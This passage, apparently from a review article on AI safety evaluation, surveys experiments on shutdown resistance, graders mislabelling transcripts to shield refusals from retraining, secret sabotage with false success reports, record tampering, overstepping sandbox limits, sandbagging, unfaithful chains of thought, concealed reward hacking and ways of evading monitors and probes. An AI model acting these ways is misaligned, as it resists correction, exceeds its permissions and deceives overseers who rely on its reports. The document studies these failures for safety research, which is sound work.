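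The experiments establish that changing the wording changed the model's conduct, but there are two interpretations of why. On the DeepMind reading, the instructions were ambiguous, and the model complied once it was told which order ranked higher. Alternatively, the model understood the instructions but prioritized finishing the task, and gave way only to an emphatic order. Critics of the DeepMind reading found this second possibility worrying because being switched off interferes with almost any task. They argued that a capable agent will therefore keep finding the same reason to resist, and that nobody can write an exception for every unwelcome shortcut it might discover. The DeepMind side replied that an agent whose priorities can be reordered by a plain sentence is far safer than one that carries a fixed aim from job to job. The experiments do not settle this dispute because both sides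 expected the same results.

These cases also don't show how common resistance is. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems resist in some situations, but suggests reading most of Palisade's results for twelve other models as evidence against widespread resistance. It also questions whether these cases support the claim that future systems will resist when the outcome would be catastrophic. The rates above come from 2025 models and may not hold for later ones.

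### Anthropic's simulations in summer 2026

One of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues is a cleaner experiment. Developers increasingly use one model to grade another, and the simulation tested whether a grader would misreport the other model's behavior if it disliked the consequences. The researchers collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused its operator's requests on ethical grounds, such as a request to help with an experiment designed to distress AI subjects. The grader had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was no for every transcript.

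The versions of the grading task differed in only one sentence. In the standard version, the grader read that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would be used to train such refusals out of future models. In the reversed version, it read that transcripts labelled "compliant" would be used as examples to avoid, which would strengthen the refusals. Each model graded 90 times per version. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of the standard calls and 3.3% of the reversed ones. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of the standard calls, 16.7% of the reversed ones, and 27.8% when the sentence was missing. The transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same, so the announced use of the label must have changed the models' answers, a cause the researchers established without examining the models' internals.

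Ambiguity again accounted for some of the wrong labels. Some graders wrote that a model which refuses on ethical grounds is complying with a higher instruction. When the researchers specified that any refusal counts as non-compliance, Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, but 75.6% of its replies now contained no valid label, mostly because it declined to choose. The researchers then returned to the looser definition and added a "decline to label" option, which the Claude graders mostly used. Several still gave the wrong label under the standard version, from 4.4% of calls for Mythos Preview to 26.7% for Sonnet 4.6, and these rates fell to 3.3% or less when the consequence was reversed. Confusion about the question does not easily explain these wrong labels, because the graders could have abstained.

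The effect also appeared in a longer task, in which each model ran a whole audit of another model and then wrote a verdict. Opus 4.6 mislabelled all ten standard runs, Sonnet 4.6 mislabelled seven of ten, and GPT-5.4 mislabelled none. When the consequence was reversed, none of the 30 verdicts was wrong.

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking companies by these numbers. GPT-5.5 mislabelled only 11.1% of the standard calls and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1%, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to care about. Small technical choices also affected the scores. Opus 4.8 first scored 50.0% because a length limit cut off some of its deliberations before it reached an answer, and its score rose to 74.4% when the researchers raised the limit.

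The longer simulations are better at showing what models will do than why. In the scenario where Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged a training run it objected to, it interfered in 19 of 20 trials, 11 times secretly. In the main example, it replaced a required file with one full of zeros and then reported success. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never did so in 200 trials, though many interfered openly without permission, including Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20 trials.

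In another simulation, the founder of a failing start-up asked an agent to tidy away the record of a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Opus 4.8 in one. GPT-5.5 was especially inconsistent. In some runs it helped the founder deceive his investors, in one it refused to send them the misleading notice, and in another it secretly warned them after he had told it to stop. An investigator who had only one of these transcripts could easily have concluded that GPT-5.5 tends to help with deception, or that it tends to report it.

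### What a clean record rules out

Twenty runs are enough to show that a model sometimes does something. They are a weak basis for saying that it doesn't. Suppose an agent departs from its instructions in a fraction p of jobs, each independent of the others. The chance of seeing no departure in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

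For 3,000 clean tests the bound is about 0.1%, so a customer who then used the agent a million times could still see about 1,000 departures. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean tests. For the 1,000 clean runs at DeepMind, the bound is 0.3%. A model with 20 clean runs in the sabotage scenario might still sabotage up to about 14% of runs.

These bounds also assume that the tests resemble actual use. Suppose the agent leaves its network only when a file it needs is missing, which happens in one job in 10,000. If the company tests it on 3,000 randomly chosen jobs, there is a 74% chance that none involves a missing file. Bollinger and colleagues describe another surprise in deployment. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services received a routine bug to fix, decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system,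 and caused a 13-hour outage. They think the main gap in current monitoring is between laboratory evaluation and daily use inside an institution, with old software and hurried operators.

Testers can construct rare circumstances on purpose, as Lynch and colleagues did. This may reveal a failure that random sampling would have missed, but it doesn't show how often the failure happens in ordinary use. To estimate that, testers need separate data on how often the circumstance arises in real jobs.

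No number of tests helps against a model that behaves well because it is under test. Seth and Sankarapu rest their case on this point: a model that hides a trait during evaluation leaves the same record as a model that never had it. In terms of probability,

odds of the trait after testing = odds before × P(record | trait) / P(record | no trait)

If the model hides the trait perfectly, the two probabilities are equal and the odds don't change, no matter how many tests it is given. The same problem affects tests of capabilities. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites research by van der Weij and colleagues in which language models that had been prompted or trained to do so underperformed selectively on tests of dangerous capabilities. A model that fails such a test may therefore still have the capability, although one that passes does have it.

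The argument is weaker against a model that hides a trait imperfectly. If the trait would show in one of every 1,000 tests on average, the chance of a clean record over 3,000 tests is 5%. Someone who initially gave the trait a 10% probability should lower that to about 0.5% after seeing such a record. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the model recognises tests and how reliably it controls itself. Researchers can measure both only to a degree, because they can only count slips in models they already know have the trait, and those may not be the models that hide it best.

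### Recognising a test

One way to measure how well a model recognizes tests is to show it a mixture of transcripts from tests and real use and ask which are which. Konrad and colleagues report that, in a study by Needham and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The score is the chance that the judge rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, and its successors may well score higher.

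The 2026 simulations provide more recent but cruder counts of how often a model wrote that it might be in an evaluation. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 12 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash in five, and the models from other companies in at most two. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the only model that repeatedly sabotaged in secret. Within its own runs, however, the link between suspicion and secret sabotage was weak. It sabotaged secretly in seven of the 12 runs where it voiced suspicion and in four of the eight where it did not.

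A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment at Anthropic that addressed this by suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being evaluated. The model's rate of blackmail in an older scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. This suggests that the model had avoided blackmail partly because it recognised the test, although suppressing representations may disturb a model in other ways.

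Recognizing a test can make a model look either better or worse than it is. In 33% of the non-compliant runs in the DeepMind shutdown experiments, Gemini questioned whether the notice was part of the real challenge. When it was instructed in advance to accept shutdown, fewer runs were non-compliant, but it raised this question in 89% of them. A model that takes the shutdown for a puzzle may resist it in the laboratory but accept it on a real computer. In earlier Anthropic work mentioned by the Palisade team, by contrast, models acted to preserve themselves more often when they wrote that they believed the situation was real. Testers who find signs of recognition therefore know that the rate they measured is unreliable, but not whether it is too high or too low.

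### Why conduct does not settle aims

Even with a complete list of what an agent would do in every possible circumstance, investigators could not deduce what it wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a version of this in 2018. They modeled conduct as the result of a reward function R, which represents what the agent values, and a planner p, which turns values into actions. Observers see only the result, p(R). An agent that pursues R competently acts exactly like one that values the opposite, −R, and always chooses the worst means to it. An agent that values nothing and follows a fixed set of habits can also act the same way. Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because the strange pairs of planner and reward can be about as simple as the sensible one. Observers have to add an assumption that they cannot get from the conduct itself, such as that the agent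 is reasonably good at getting what it wants.

People assume this about each other every day, and it seems fair to assume it about an agent that has just found its way out of a network. In practice, it is harder to distinguish between sensible aims that have so far called for the same actions. For example, the graders that protected refusals may have wanted to preserve their own values in later versions of themselves, to keep any AI system from helping with surveillance, or to frustrate what they took for manipulation. Under any of these aims, reversing the consequence should reduce the wrong labels. An experimenter could tell the grader that the labels will train another company's model, which should matter much less to a grader protecting its own successors. Each such experiment rules out some aims, but conduct alone never guarantees that only one remains.

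It is possible to establish what caused a model's behavior without knowing the model's aim. For example, there is good evidence that a conflict between two instructions caused much of the shutdown resistance in the DeepMind environment. Whether the models cared about the task itself, a grader's approval or something else remains an open question. The answer matters most for predicting how the same model will behave in a quite different job.

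### What the law asks for

Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments have begun to ask for assurances that tests of conduct cannot support. They say such tests are not enough to show that a system has no hidden objectives or does not deceive, and that internal evidence is necessary. They review 21 legal and policy documents. Seventeen are instruments from 13 jurisdictions, including parts of the EU AI Act, California's SB-53, South Korea's AI Basic Act and guidelines from India, Japan and Singapore. The other four are for comparison: a 2019 OECD recommendation, a United Nations resolution, developers' own safety frameworks, and SB-1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed.

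For each document, the paper compares the access its evidence requires with the access outside evaluators normally get. Three entries are red, meaning evaluators currently lack the necessary access: the EU Act's provisions on human oversight and conformity checks, SB-53 and the vetoed bill. (The paper's text counts four.) Sixteen are amber, meaning special access arrangements could at least partly close the gap. Only Singapore's testing scheme is partly green, because tests of conduct can show much of what it covers, such as bias and robustness. The UN resolution has no rating. The paper cites Article 14 of the EU Act as an example of the mismatch, because it requires that human overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output but does not specify how anyone would establish that an interpretation is correct.

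The inventory supports a weaker claim than the paper's title makes. By the paper's own account, SB-53 explicitly requires a developer to report how it assesses catastrophic risks and to give notice of critical incidents within 15 days. The requirement to show that a model has no hidden objectives is the paper's interpretation of what such a report assumes. The paper acknowledges that a developer can obey the law without closing the gap, that legislators may have chosen to regulate procedures because certainty was out of reach, and that only four of the 21 entries were checked against the primary legal text. The more defensible conclusion is that someone who receives a developer's assurance about a model's aims has no good way to check it.

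They also say that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap on its own, and they cite several disappointing results for its methods. They propose a voluntary trial in which outside evaluators try to reproduce three kinds of internal evidence: a probe, an activation-patching result, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. If the evidence cannot be reproduced, they want governments to ask for narrower assurances. The trial would cover only claims of the form "the model reliably does this in that context", such as refusing to help with biological weapons. It would not test for the absence of hidden objectives, where they consider conduct to be the weakest evidence. They say they would substantially revise their view if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives from conduct alone before release. Blind audits of models with planted aims have some bearing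 on whether evaluators could do this.

### Whether deployment has to wait

Konrad and colleagues argue that people need not understand a model's workings before they let it work. Hospitals authorise surgeons without a theory of how the surgeon thinks, relying instead on examinations, supervised practice, records of outcomes, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. For AI systems, Konrad and colleagues propose six conditions: a defined area of use, outputs that somebody can check independently, monitoring after release, a named party who is responsible, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for revoking permission. Permission requires all six.

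They add that understanding may not help as much as people hope. In a clinical study they cite, researchers could detect hazards in a model's internal representations 53 percentage points more often than the model acted on them in its output. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of thirty experts, likewise says that explanations and logs can support oversight but do not by themselves amount to compliance with the law. It says accountability depends on reconstructing the circumstances in which an agent acted, including the data, the model version and the approvals. Even reconstructing what the agent did can be difficult, since another company may hold the logs.

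For ordinary uses this is persuasive. A hospital can let an agent draft appointment letters without knowing why it chooses its words, because someone can read each letter and switch the agent off. But the external checks are often missing too. Konrad and colleagues cite a review in which only 9.0% of the documents for AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration contained a prospective study of how the device performs after release. They also call tests of conduct necessary but not sufficient, for some of the same reasons as Seth and Sankarapu, such as that models can recognise tests and underperform on purpose.

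The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because deciding whether to permit a system's use differs from knowing its aims. Revoking permission works well when failures are small, visible and reversible, so that the early ones serve as a warning. It offers little protection against a model that behaves well until departing from its instructions would do serious and lasting damage. In the test-network case, the company can withdraw the agent without knowing why it left the network, but before putting it back to work, the company has to know whether a clearer list of addresses would be enough to prevent a repeat.

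## Whether models state their real reasons

The agent that left the test network probably wrote out a chain of thought first. If it reads "the list only says where I start, so this server is allowed", the agent seems to have misread its instructions. If it reads "nobody will check where the file came from", the agent seems to have expected not to be caught, which is a worse problem for the company. Either sentence would give investigators a candidate reason in minutes, whereas re-runs take hundreds of trials. The text also comes from the incident itself, while re-runs only show what the agent tends to do from the same starting point.

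A language model's chain of thought can show how it reached an answer. The model produces text in small pieces, and it computes each piece by passing everything so far through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much work it can do in one pass. If a problem takes more, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, and anyone with access to the chain of thought can read them too. But a model may also reach an answer in a single pass and then write a plausible argument for it. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, call the text "computation" when the model needs it to reach the answer and "rationalization" when the model has already reached it, using terms from Emmons and colleagues (2025).

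### The hint experiment

Researchers can measure how often models leave out a cause by supplying the cause themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours C. If the answer changes to C, they treat the hint as the cause and check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges it:

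faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all answers that switched to the hint

This experiment re-runs a prompt with a single edit. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023. They showed that suggested answers and patterns in the position of the correct option swayed models whose explanations never mentioned them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave six kinds of hint to two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer reasoning is not a sign that a model is being candid.

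Young repeated the experiment on twelve models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Young used two automatic methods to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and their results differed greatly.

| Model | Faithful, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Faithful, by keyword search and then a panel of three models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
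| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| All twelve models | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the twelve models by one method and first by the other. The keyword search counts any mention of the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on it. A model that writes "the professor says C, but let me work it out" and then reasons its way to C passes the keyword search but may fail Claude Sonnet 4's stricter test.

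Young's 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 is nearly double the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests the gap could reflect more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. No single percentage therefore describes how faithful a model is, and the differences between kinds of hint may be more useful. Models acknowledged a hint about their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5% of cases and a professor's opinion in 53.9%, but an answer key obtained without authorization in 79.4%. Cornish and Rogers, whom Young cites, found a larger difference in DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This might partly reassure an investigator, since models seem to mention rule-breaking most readily.

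Some of the switches must have been coincidences, because almost any change to a prompt can change a model's answer. A model that doesn't mention a hint it ignored has omitted nothing. Dhoot and colleagues allow for this by subtracting how often the model picks the same wrong option when there is no hint:

Δ = share of answers that follow the hint without acknowledging it − share that pick that option with no hint

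The study tested eleven models, including several from 2026, each on 60 science questions that it could usually answer. When a tag beside the question contained a wrong answer, Δ ranged from 0.03 for two open-weight models to 0.38 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which means that GPT-5.5 silently took the hint on at least 38% of the questions. How readily a model followed hints did not predict how often it hid their influence. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, was the most easily swayed but hid the hint's influence only moderately often.

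Researchers also disagree about whether leaving out a hint makes the reasoning false. A hint towards C may lead a model to look for arguments for C, and those arguments may then produce the answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a paper in which Zaman and Srivastava found that, for some models, other measures of faithfulness accepted more than half of the explanations that the hint test had rejected. This is a fair defence of the written steps, but it doesn't help an investigator much, because someone who reads only the arguments for C still won't learn why the model looked for them.

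### What the user gets to read

Most users see only the final answer, not the chain of thought. Young searched both for words connected with the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young calls this suppression, but a keyword search can't establish that, since an answer may be too short to discuss where it came from. The search does show how much information outsiders lose when they can't see the chain of thought.

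The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a similar comparison in April 2026, in a setting where the omission matters more. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* tested Claude models as research agents inside simulated AI companies. None of them began to sabotage the research unprompted. AISI then had the models continue from a work history, written by another model, in which an agent had already started sabotaging the project. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

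AISI compared each model's private reasoning with its outputs in the cases where the history included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage. In 65% of these cases, Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage while presenting its work as benign, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI is uncertain what causes the difference. The 65% is not an estimate of how often Mythos Preview misleads its users, because it comes from a small group of runs whose openings were written by another model. It is a strong reason to give investigators the chain of thought, because anyone reading only the outputs of those runs would have missed the sabotage.

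Questioning a model afterwards may not help. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable widely released model at its launch in September 2026, through a simulated research task 10,000 times. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model falsified data labels in 17 of the runs and sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction when asked follow-up questions. In AISI experiments described in The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Claude Mythos 5 agreed when asked that attacking a target would be harmful and then attacked it.

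### Asking a model about its internal state

A model that misreports its reasons may be concealing them or may have no access to them. Experimenters can test its access by creating an internal state themselves and checking whether the model reports it.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, tested whether a model can detect and name a concept inserted into its activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations while it processed a word, then subtracted the average for many other words to get a pattern for that concept. He added the pattern to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation, told the model that he might have inserted a thought, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an inserted thought and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It reported none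 in 100 trials where nothing was inserted.

By the rule for clean records, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. If the model reports an inserted thought, the odds that there was one rise by a factor of at least 0.20/0.03, or nearly seven. If it reports nothing, the odds fall only to about 0.8 times their previous value, so a model's admission is much stronger evidence than its denial.

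Two follow-ups from 2026 suggest that some of the denials are a habit. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found in *Latent Introspection* that a Qwen model almost always denied an insertion even though its activations contained a clear sign of it. After they gave the model accurate information about how introspection in language models might work, its hit rate rose from under 1% to around 40%, with hardly any more false alarms. Macar and colleagues traced the ability to detect insertions to the later stages of training in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. When they suppressed the activity pattern associated with refusing requests, models reported insertions much more often.

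These hit rates for noticing concepts inserted from outside do not measure whether a model would notice an aim it acquired in training, because such an aim is part of how the model normally works. Experimenters can also fool a model about what it intended. When Lindsey put an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it, the model usually called the word an accident. When he also inserted the matching concept into the model's earlier activations, it more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes made up a reason for it, much as people can explain choices they never made.

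### Training that teaches concealment

Developers have also used chains of thought to catch misconduct. In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend, for example by subverting the tests that check its code. They used GPT-4o to monitor a more capable model. GPT-4o caught more of the cheating when it could read the model's chain of thought than when it saw only the actions. The model often stated its plans explicitly. ZME Science's *A New Study Reveals AI Is Hiding Its True Intent* quotes OpenAI's example of a model writing "Let's hack".

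Baker and colleagues then used the monitor in training, penalizing the model for reasoning that looked like cheating. At first the model cheated less. Later it went on cheating but stopped writing about it. A simplified reward makes the problem easy to see:

reward = task score − penalty if the monitor objects to the reasoning

Suppose a model cannot solve a task honestly. Cheating earns 10 points, but the model loses 8 if it writes down its plan to cheat. It gets 0 for failing honestly, 2 for cheating and writing down the plan, and 10 for cheating without mentioning it. Training that shifts the weights towards higher reward will favour cheating without disclosing it.

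Models may not state their real reasons even without the penalty. Chen and colleagues rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to, and did not penalize anything in the reasoning. The models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. According to Exame, they often wrote false justifications for the wrong answers.

Dhoot and colleagues looked for the stage of training at which concealment appears, using four published versions of OLMo-3, an open model. After training on worked examples, the model followed hints most often but was also most open about it. It would derive the correct answer, notice that the hint conflicted with it, and say that it was going with the hint anyway. After the next stage, which used pairs of better and worse responses, the model followed hints less often. When it did follow one, it tended to construct an argument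 that led to the hinted answer and present it as its own insight. Further reinforcement learning did not restore the earlier openness. The study covered one family of models and one set of questions, so other training methods may work differently, but it suggests that a developer can make a model less open without intending to.

### The decline in monitorability

Stated reasoning can be useful even if it isn't fully faithful. Researchers call a model monitorable to the extent that a monitor can work out from the available evidence what the model did. OpenAI measures this with a set of tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. The monitor has to tell whether a planted change influenced an answer, which steps a model took to solve a problem, or whether its output has some property, such as a reward hack. OpenAI uses a score that *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as

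g-mean² = share of real cases the monitor catches × share of innocent cases it clears

A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, however many real cases it catches.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, monitors did worse on Astra for most lengths of reasoning, whether they read only the chain of thought or the actions as well. OpenAI attributes most of the drop to shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty, and the gap narrowed when it compared reasoning of similar length.

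In a few tests the gap remained. In one, a patient's opinion planted in health questions shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave what looked like an independent rationale in its reasoning, as in the hint experiment. In a coding test, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol said more plainly that it was bypassing a constraint.

A monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests, this was because Astra's final answers cited the planted information more often. In another test, researchers told both models to smuggle out confidential figures. GPT-5.6 Sol hid them in acrostics and image captions, while Astra used conspicuous blocks of encoded text, so the monitor scored higher on Astra. OpenAI notes that Astra's intent to hide the figures was no weaker.

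OpenAI also measures controllability, which is how well a model can shape its chain of thought on request, for instance by avoiding certain words. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI study of 13 models found scores between 0.1% and 15.4%, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so the system card compares chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of these, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. When asked a history question and told to think about something else, Astra described a ceramic mug on a sunlit desk and then gave the right answer.

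A model that can write about a mug on request cannot necessarily hide a plan. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability and monitorability across twelve models and found that the relationship between them depended on the kind of instruction and the kind of test. OpenAI's direct tests of evasion are more worrying. When researchers told Astra to underperform deliberately, it did so without alerting monitors built to detect this. In one evaluation, telling it that a monitor would read its chain of thought made it write much less. However, in a test of prompted sabotage, a sensitive monitor that read everything caught almost every case.

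OpenAI does not know the cause. It is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training, and it found that controllability rose together with the ability to do tasks without writing anything down. Forkast says a design called recurrent depth made the model's internal traces less legible. OpenAI is quite confident that architecture changes do not explain the rise in controllability, but they may have affected monitorability in other ways.

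A monitor can also miss more violations when it reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions. Exame describes a simulation in which AISI used a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to check records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI has not said how many records AISI used or why the monitor got worse. AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. A monitor may also accept a plausible excuse that it would not have thought of. Anthropic lists biased reasoning as a recurring problem in its own models' incidents. Exame also mentions studies in which reading the reasoning helped monitors, so the result may depend on the monitor as much as on the model it checks.

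### Whether the exceptions are the dangerous cases

Emmons and colleagues gave the main argument for optimism, which is that serious misconduct is usually difficult, so a model has to reason about it in writing. They tested this by making the hint harder to use, giving a calculation whose result pointed to the wrong answer instead of stating that answer. Gemini models could not reliably do the calculation without writing it out, and they seldom followed the hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

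Dhoot and colleagues found much the same in their eleven models. For most of them, silent use of the calculated hint fell close to the no-hint baseline; GPT-5.5's Δ, for example, dropped from 0.38 to 0.05. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed the harder hints fairly often, but almost always disclosed it. The researchers could not tell whether models ignored these hints because they failed to decode them or because working through them openly made the models less likely to use them. Either effect would help a monitor in this test, but one might fade sooner than the other as models improve.

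A model's need for written reasoning also depends on the model and the task. Dhoot and colleagues measured it as

necessity = accuracy with the chain of thought − accuracy when the model must answer at once

For multiplying long numbers, necessity was between 0.44 and 0.56 for GPT-5.5 but at most 0.12 for Opus 4.8, which could do most of the multiplication without writing it down. So a developer cannot assume that if one model has to write down its reasoning for a task, another does too. What models have to write down is also changing. The Astra system card refers to AISI tests suggesting that the length of tasks Astra can do without a chain of thought, measured by how long they take a person, may have grown about tenfold.

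Models often wrote out the calculation even when they did not need to. The rate of silently following a hint did not exceed 30% for any combination of model and hint type. Dhoot and colleagues find this encouraging but point out that a model that explains itself by habit could lose that habit in training, whereas a model that needs the text could not do the task without it. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers were among those who called readable reasoning valuable but "fragile" in 2025.

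Both camps can accept these results and still disagree about how much reasoning a dangerous departure requires. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a hard task inside innocent-looking text. It concludes that evasion may be largely limited to misconduct that takes little reasoning. Such misconduct could still cause serious harm. Deliberately failing a safety test takes little reasoning, and approving bad code may also take little.

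The argument from necessity has another gap. A hard task forces a model to write out how to do it, but the decision to do it may be easy enough to need no writing. The agent in the test network might need a page of text to find the open connection and work out the right commands, but not to choose a high score over staying inside the boundary. Its chain of thought could then accurately describe how it got out without mentioning why it chose to.

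The reasoning can still rule out some explanations. In another set of simulations, AISI gave Astra difficult security exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In a subset of runs chosen as likely to produce violations, Astra discussed the limits of the exercise every time and often went beyond them anyway, so it had not simply overlooked them. But readers cannot tell from the reasoning alone whether Astra took silence about the internet for permission, so AISI tested this by editing the instructions. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

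OpenAI says it will not accept further loss of monitoring beyond a limit it has not specified, unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behavior extends beyond its training. It is investigating alternatives, including monitoring the model's activations.

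## What can be read from a model's internal activity

A model has to compute activations to act, even when it doesn't write out its reasoning, so activations are an obvious alternative for monitoring it. But they are unlabelled numbers that have to be interpreted. Some researchers train detectors to recognise patterns that tend to accompany lying or some other property. Others alter a pattern and see whether the model then acts differently, which tests more directly whether the pattern is a cause of the behaviour. Detectors need much less computation, though, and a developer can run them on everything an agent does.

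### How a probe works

The simplest detector is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property. To build one for lying, a company would collect responses that it has labelled as lies or as honest, run the model on each, and record the activations at one of its layers, usually thousands of numbers per token. A standard statistical procedure then finds the weights that best separate the two groups. For a new response, the probe computes a weighted sum,

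score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are the probe's weights and b is a constant. With only three activations of 0.8, −0.3 and 1.2, weights of 1.5, −2 and 0.5, and a constant of −1, the score would be 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 1.4. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, which has to compute the activations anyway.

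Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published an influential set of deception probes in 2025. They trained the probes to use a model's activations to distinguish statements of fact that followed an instruction to be honest from those that followed an instruction to deceive (Cooney, Africa and Irving, *Did you lie?*, 2026). They then tested the probes on scenarios in which the model deceived people without being asked to, such as one about insider trading (*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, 2026). They reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. AUROC here is the chance that a probe scores a deceptive response higher than an honest one.

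To use a probe, a company also has to choose a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues aimed for one that 1% of ordinary chat responses would exceed. That sounds strict, but suppose a service produces a million responses a day and 100 of them are lies. A probe that catches 95 of the lies will also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real. Long jobs make this worse. If an honest agent takes 200 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

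1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

To limit false alarms to one honest job in a hundred, the company would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.005% per step. It could still use the probe as a filter and have a slower, more expensive monitor read only the roughly 10,000 flagged responses instead of all one million.

A probe can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at a strict threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but caught only 18.9% of the falsified runs at a false-alarm rate of 1% per turn, and 56.8% at 2%. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports a probe on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that had an AUROC of 0.936 on one dataset but flagged none of the 139 lies in it. This can happen when a dataset's lies score higher than its honest responses, but all of them score below a threshold chosen on other text.

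Small decisions about the threshold matter too. When Cooney and co-authors at AISI repeated the 2025 study, they could reproduce its result only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, but the probe classified each response by the average score of its tokens. After they corrected this, the share of lies caught at a 1% false alarm rate on one dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

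### Whether probes detect lying

A probe learns whatever distinguishes the deceptive examples from the honest ones, which may be something other than lying. If an instruction to deceive precedes every deceptive example, the probe may detect the instruction instead. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) used a game to test probes trained this way and found that they did not consistently rank the model's lies above its honest answers. Probes can also be sensitive to writing style. In Kumar's *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes scored at least 0.998 on clean data, but their scores collapsed when the style of the text changed. Adding varied styles to the training data restored the average score to about 0.98, even on styles not used in training, so developers can fix this weakness.

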